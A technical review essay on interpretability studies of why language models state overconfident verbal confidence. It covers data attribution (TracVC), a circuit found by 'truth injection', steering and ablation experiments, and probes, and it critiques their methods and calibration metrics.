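Post-training had no consistent effect either. DPO or reinforcement learning on checkable answers raised the ratio in OLMo-7B and a Llama model, but not in the OLMo2 models. A model's ratio generally stayed on the same side of 1 through all stages, which the paper takes as a sign that pretraining matters more. Size and architecture could also explain this, since post-training doesn't change them.

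### What the ratio leaves unexplained

The ratios hardly change when the stated number is left out of the calculation, as the table's last column shows. The paper presents this as evidence that the method is robust, but one would expect a method for explaining a stated number to give results that depend on that number. The loss covers the whole exchange, so the question, the answer and the fixed wording of the request probably dominate the gradient.

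The scores also don't show whether a document raises or lowers the model's stated confidence. A high score means that the document makes the model's reply more likely, whether that reply is "0.9" or "0.3". A ratio built from such scores therefore can't show why one model states higher confidence than another. That would require scoring each document by its effect on the average confidence the model would state.

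TracVC takes gradients only with respect to the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. Unless the network also uses these numbers to produce its output, a text has no gradient for tokens it doesn't contain, so only tokens that occur in both texts can add to the similarity. The gradient passes through all the higher layers, so the similarity reflects more than a count of shared words. Still, a document that makes the same point in different words would get a low similarity score, and the earlier word-based search would probably have missed it.

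The paper searched the same index of pretraining text for all the OLMo models, so the contents of the index can't explain why OLMo2-13B has a pretraining ratio of 0.75 and OLMo2-7B one of 1.12. The ratios must differ because the models gave different replies, which changes what the search retrieves, and because their gradients differ. So although the method is meant to trace confidence to data, the difference it measured here is between the networks.

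For OLMo2-13B, content-related documents had higher average influence than confidence-related ones, although the ratio indicates the opposite. Both results can be true. Suppose there are three questions with one document of each kind, and the content-related documents score 0.30, 0.02 and 0.02 while the confidence-related ones all score 0.05. The content-related documents have the higher average, 0.11 against 0.05, but they score higher on only one question and lower on two, for a ratio of 0.5. The claim that confidence-related text has more influence therefore depends on whether a few large scores should count for more than many small ones.

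No model was retrained to check the scores. The paper states that gradient scores for single documents can be noisy and can predict the effects of retraining poorly, so it reports totals. One could test the scores by removing the highest-scoring confidence-related examples from the post-training data, repeating the training from the same starting point, and checking whether stated confidence changes more than it does after removing random examples.

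### A circuit for high stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the network components that produce high stated confidence. They had instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99.

For each wrong answer, Zhao and colleagues made a second prompt that replaced the model's answer with the correct one. They call this truth injection. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, a model answered "architect". The second prompt changed only that answer, to "politician". Any difference in the confidence that follows must come from the change of answer.

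To measure confidence before the model writes a number, they compared the logits of high and low numbers:

$$L = \text{mean logit of } \{70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99\} - \text{mean logit of } \{0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30\}$$

The logit for each number is that of its first token. Across pairs of prompts on the PopQA dataset, changes in $L$ correlated with changes in stated confidence at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama. Unlike the stated number, $L$ is a smooth function of the network's activations, so one can compute its gradient.

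They then treated the network as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from $a$ to $b$ if the output of $a$ contributes to the input of $b$. Each edge receives the score

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{input}_b} \cdot \big(\text{out}_a^{\text{own answer}} - \text{out}_a^{\text{true answer}}\big)$$

If the output of $a$ is 2 units higher with the model's own answer, and each unit reaching $b$ raises $L$ by 0.5, the edge from $a$ to $b$ scores 2 × 0.5 = 1. The gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for an important component, so the score uses the average gradient over five points between the two prompts.

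Zhao and colleagues found that keeping only the 2,000 to 3,000 highest-scoring edges was enough to reproduce at least 70% of the difference in $L$ between the two prompts. As they kept more edges, this share levelled off above 85%. Removing the top 3,000 edges, less than 0.6% of the total in each network, eliminated 74% to 79% of $L$ in the four combinations of model and dataset they tested. For Qwen on PopQA, $L$ fell from 10.05 to 2.13.

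In Qwen, the most important components were mostly MLP layers in the last third of the network. In Llama, replacing the activation of one attention head in layer 14 had a larger effect than replacing that of any other single component. Within each model, the top ten components were largely the same across datasets, which suggests that the circuit isn't specific to one kind of question.

The contributions of single components aren't additive. Replacing the activations of Qwen's top ten components one at a time lowered $L$ by a total of 20.3, but replacing them all together lowered it by only 8.5. If a signal passes through several components in turn, interrupting it at any of them has much of the same effect, so adding the separate results counts the same signal more than once.

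### Own answers and other answers

In control experiments on Qwen, the effect depended little on whether the substituted answer was correct. The correct answer lowered $L$ by 8.50 on average, a plausible wrong answer ("priest" in the example) lowered it by 7.71, and an unrelated phrase ("board game") lowered it by 8.68. The correct answer and the plausible wrong one also produced the same top ten components. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit raises confidence in the answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether it is true.

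Some of this may be ordinary uncertainty rather than a bias. If a model gives "architect" a higher probability than any other answer, it should rate "politician" and "priest" lower. The experiment would separate the two explanations better if it compared answers the model had given similar probabilities.

The circuit also covers only some of the model's errors. Zhao and colleagues selected cases in which truth injection sharply lowered $L$. When they repeated the search on cases in which it raised $L$, they found a different circuit with none of the same top ten components. A model's average stated confidence depends on both kinds of case and on its correct answers.

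Zhao and colleagues replaced component activations only at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write the number. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found signs that some of the computation happens at earlier positions. It corrupted the answer in prompts to Gemma 3 27B, then restored the activations at one position at a time. The results suggest that the model gathers information about confidence at the line break just after the answer and later transfers it to the position where the number begins. The paper notes that other mechanisms may operate alongside this one.

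This could explain why several early layers in Llama ranked highly in Zhao and colleagues' edge scores but had no effect when they replaced activations one layer at a time. Both prompts end in the same words, so an early layer may compute nearly the same thing at the last position whichever answer came before. Swapping two nearly identical activations can't change much, even if that layer matters a great deal at the position of the answer.

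### Calibrated by saying 20% every time

Zhao and colleagues next altered the top ten components to improve calibration. One intervention replaced each component's activation with its average over the truth-injected prompts. The other, called steering, subtracted a fraction of the average difference between activations with the model's own answer and activations with the true answer. Neither intervention changed the model's answers.

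The most striking result was for Llama on PopQA, where expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.570 to about 0.02. A model could also achieve this without any information about which answers are right. Suppose it states the same confidence $c$ for every answer and is right a fraction $a$ of the time. Then

$$\text{ECE} = |c - a|, \qquad \text{Brier score} = a(1-a) + (c-a)^2$$

With steering at a strength of 0.6, the ECE was 0.020 and the Brier score was 0.161. A constant confidence gives these values if $a(1-a)$ is 0.1606, which means an accuracy of 20.1%. (The other solution, 79.9%, doesn't fit a model that was overconfident by 57 points.) The same calculation gives 20.4% for a strength of 0.7, 20.3% for 0.8 and 20.1% for replacement with the average. These estimates nearly agree, as they should if the stated confidence had become nearly constant, because the interventions can't change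 the accuracy.

The last column of this table shows the Brier score of a constant confidence with the same ECE, assuming an accuracy of 20%:

| Intervention in Llama | ECE | Brier score | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| Steering, 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 | 0.198 |
| Steering, 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.164 |
| Steering, 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 | 0.160 |
| Steering, 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 | 0.161 |
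| Replacement with average | 0.018 | 0.161 | 0.160 |

At a strength of 0.5, the Brier score is clearly better than a constant confidence level would give, so the model's confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. At 0.6 and above, the score is no better than a constant would give. The settings with the lowest ECE therefore seem to have made the model state about 20% almost every time. This would be better than unjustified certainty, but it would not help a user decide which answers to trust.

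The match doesn't prove that the stated confidences were constant. If the true accuracy were higher than 20%, they would have to carry some information to produce the same Brier score. Measuring their spread after the intervention would be a direct check.

Steering worked less well on MMLU, where the best setting lowered Llama's ECE from 0.171 to 0.074. It also worked in the larger Qwen2.5-7B, lowering ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. But adjusting the stated numbers afterward can work as well. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the numbers using labelled answers, reached an ECE of 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. Zhao and colleagues present their interventions as a complement to such methods and don't claim better calibration. The interventions help explain confidence by showing which components can change it.

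### Attention heads and answer probabilities

*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* also altered components to reduce overconfidence, but it measured confidence as the probability of the chosen multiple-choice option, not as a number stated by the model. It sorted predictions into four groups by whether they were right and whether their probability was at least 0.5. For each group, it attached an adjustable multiplier to every attention head and trained the multipliers to preserve the model's own predictions, once with pressure to switch heads off and once with pressure to keep them on.

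A head that stays on in both cases supports the predictions in that group. The method collects the heads that support confident errors, adds those that don't support confident correct answers, ranks them, and switches off the top ones, typically six to eight. In Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, this gave an ECE of 0.049, compared with 0.057 for a single fitted temperature. The difference is small given the standard deviation of 0.009 across the method's runs.

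Switching off all the heads that supported confident errors reduced accuracy to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of these heads are therefore necessary for answering questions at all, so the list should not be read as a set of components dedicated to producing overconfidence.

The result may not carry over to stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues found only a weak question-by-question correlation between stated confidence and answer probability. They attribute much of the mismatch to instruction-tuned models, which often give their answers probabilities near 1 and state confidence near the top of the scale, leaving little variation to correlate. Those models also had a higher average ECE for stated confidence than base models (0.287 compared with 0.191). Proskurina and colleagues had found that instruction tuning more often lowered this error, so the effect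 depends on the models and prompts.

### Accuracy signals that the stated number leaves out

A model's activations can predict its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, sampled 50 answers to each question from base models with seven to eight billion parameters and recorded the fraction that were correct. They then fitted a linear probe to predict this fraction from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the predicted and actual fractions had a correlation of 0.80.

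Another probe predicted the confidence the model would state. Each probe defines a direction in activation space, and the cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model's activations contain information about accuracy, but the model fails to use it when stating its confidence.

Perpendicular directions alone don't establish this, because the values along them can still be correlated. For example, if a network's only activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), its values along the two perpendicular axes are perfectly correlated. The cosine similarity between the directions also depends on how they are defined. When Miao and Ungar defined them by subtracting average activations, it reached 0.26 for a prompt that asked only for confidence and fell to −0.63 for one that asked for confidence and a solution.

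Miao and Ungar call this reversal "reasoning contamination". But they took the activations at the end of the prompt, which asked for the confidence rating before the solution. The model had not yet written any reasoning, so the reversal must come from the instruction to solve the problem, not from the steps of a solution.

Their steering experiments are stronger evidence that the confidence direction affects the output. Adding or subtracting it raised or lowered stated confidence in all three model families. Directions computed from base models also worked in their instruction-tuned versions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, subtracting the base model's direction lowered average stated confidence from 87.8 to 11.4. Post-training therefore left at least part of this mechanism in place.

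Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set the steering strength separately for each question, so that the stated confidence would match the predicted accuracy. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the same vector for every question, which could lower stated confidence but could not add information about which answers were right. Miao and Ungar's method gets that information from a probe fitted to labelled answers, so the stated confidence is in effect the probe's prediction. This shows that the activations contain useful information, but not why the unaltered model doesn't use it.

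### Activations are not yet weights

None of this work directly explains why one model states higher confidence than another. TracVC compares kinds of document within each model. Zhao and colleagues compare two prompts given to the same model, so their circuit shows how a change of answer changes the stated confidence while the weights stay the same.

The values of $L$ can't be compared across models either. On PopQA, $L$ was 10.05 for Qwen and 4.79 for Llama, but the cases came from each model's own errors, and the two models may use different logit scales and split numbers into tokens differently. It would be better to compare the average confidence each model states for the same set of answers.

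Even with a common measure, ablation alone can't show that the difference lies in a component's weights. Suppose a component multiplies its input by a weight of 2 and adds the result to the stated confidence. It receives an input of 10 in model A and 5 in model B, so it adds 20 points in A and 10 in B. Ablating it in both models removes a gap of 10 points, even though its weight is the same in both and the difference in inputs arose in earlier layers.

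Swapping weights between a base model and its post-trained version would distinguish the two cases, because copying a component has no effect if post-training didn't change that component's weights. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing circuits before and after each stage of post-training, and weight swaps would show whether the differences matter.

### Both methods on one model

OLMo2-7B would be a good model for using both methods together, because its weights, its post-training data and the versions saved after each stage are all public. One would first fix a set of answers and measure the average confidence each version states about them. In a hypothetical example, the average might be 70 after supervised fine-tuning and 85 after DPO. The next step would be to find what produced the 15-point increase.

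To test the role of the parameters, one would find the confidence circuit in both versions and copy its DPO weights into the earlier model. If average confidence rose to 80 while accuracy held steady, and copying the same number of randomly chosen weights had little effect, the circuit's weights would account for 10 of the 15 points when copied in that direction.

To trace stated confidence to the training data, one would use gradients to estimate how much each preference pair raises the average. The gradients could cover all the weights, or only those in the circuit to show which pairs affect it. One would then remove the highest-scoring pairs and repeat DPO from the same starting weights, keeping the remaining pairs in the same order. If confidence rose only to 75, but still reached 85 when random pairs were removed instead, the selected pairs would also account for 10 points.

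The two results would describe the same 10 points if the circuit's weights also changed less in the retrained model. If those weights changed as much as before, the selected pairs must have raised confidence through other parts of the network. The circuit might also pass its test even though no small group of pairs makes much difference. The increase might then come from a slight tendency across the whole dataset or from the DPO objective itself. Training on the same preferred responses with cross-entropy could distinguish between these two causes.

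The same approach could test TracVC's comparison of sizes. Training OLMo2-13B on the 7B model's preference data and reward tasks would remove two of the known differences between the models. If the 13B model still had a ratio below 1, those differences could not be the reason, and size would be a more plausible explanation. But the ratio doesn't measure how much confidence a model states, so the experiment should also record whether the 13B model's average stated confidence moved towards the 7B model's.
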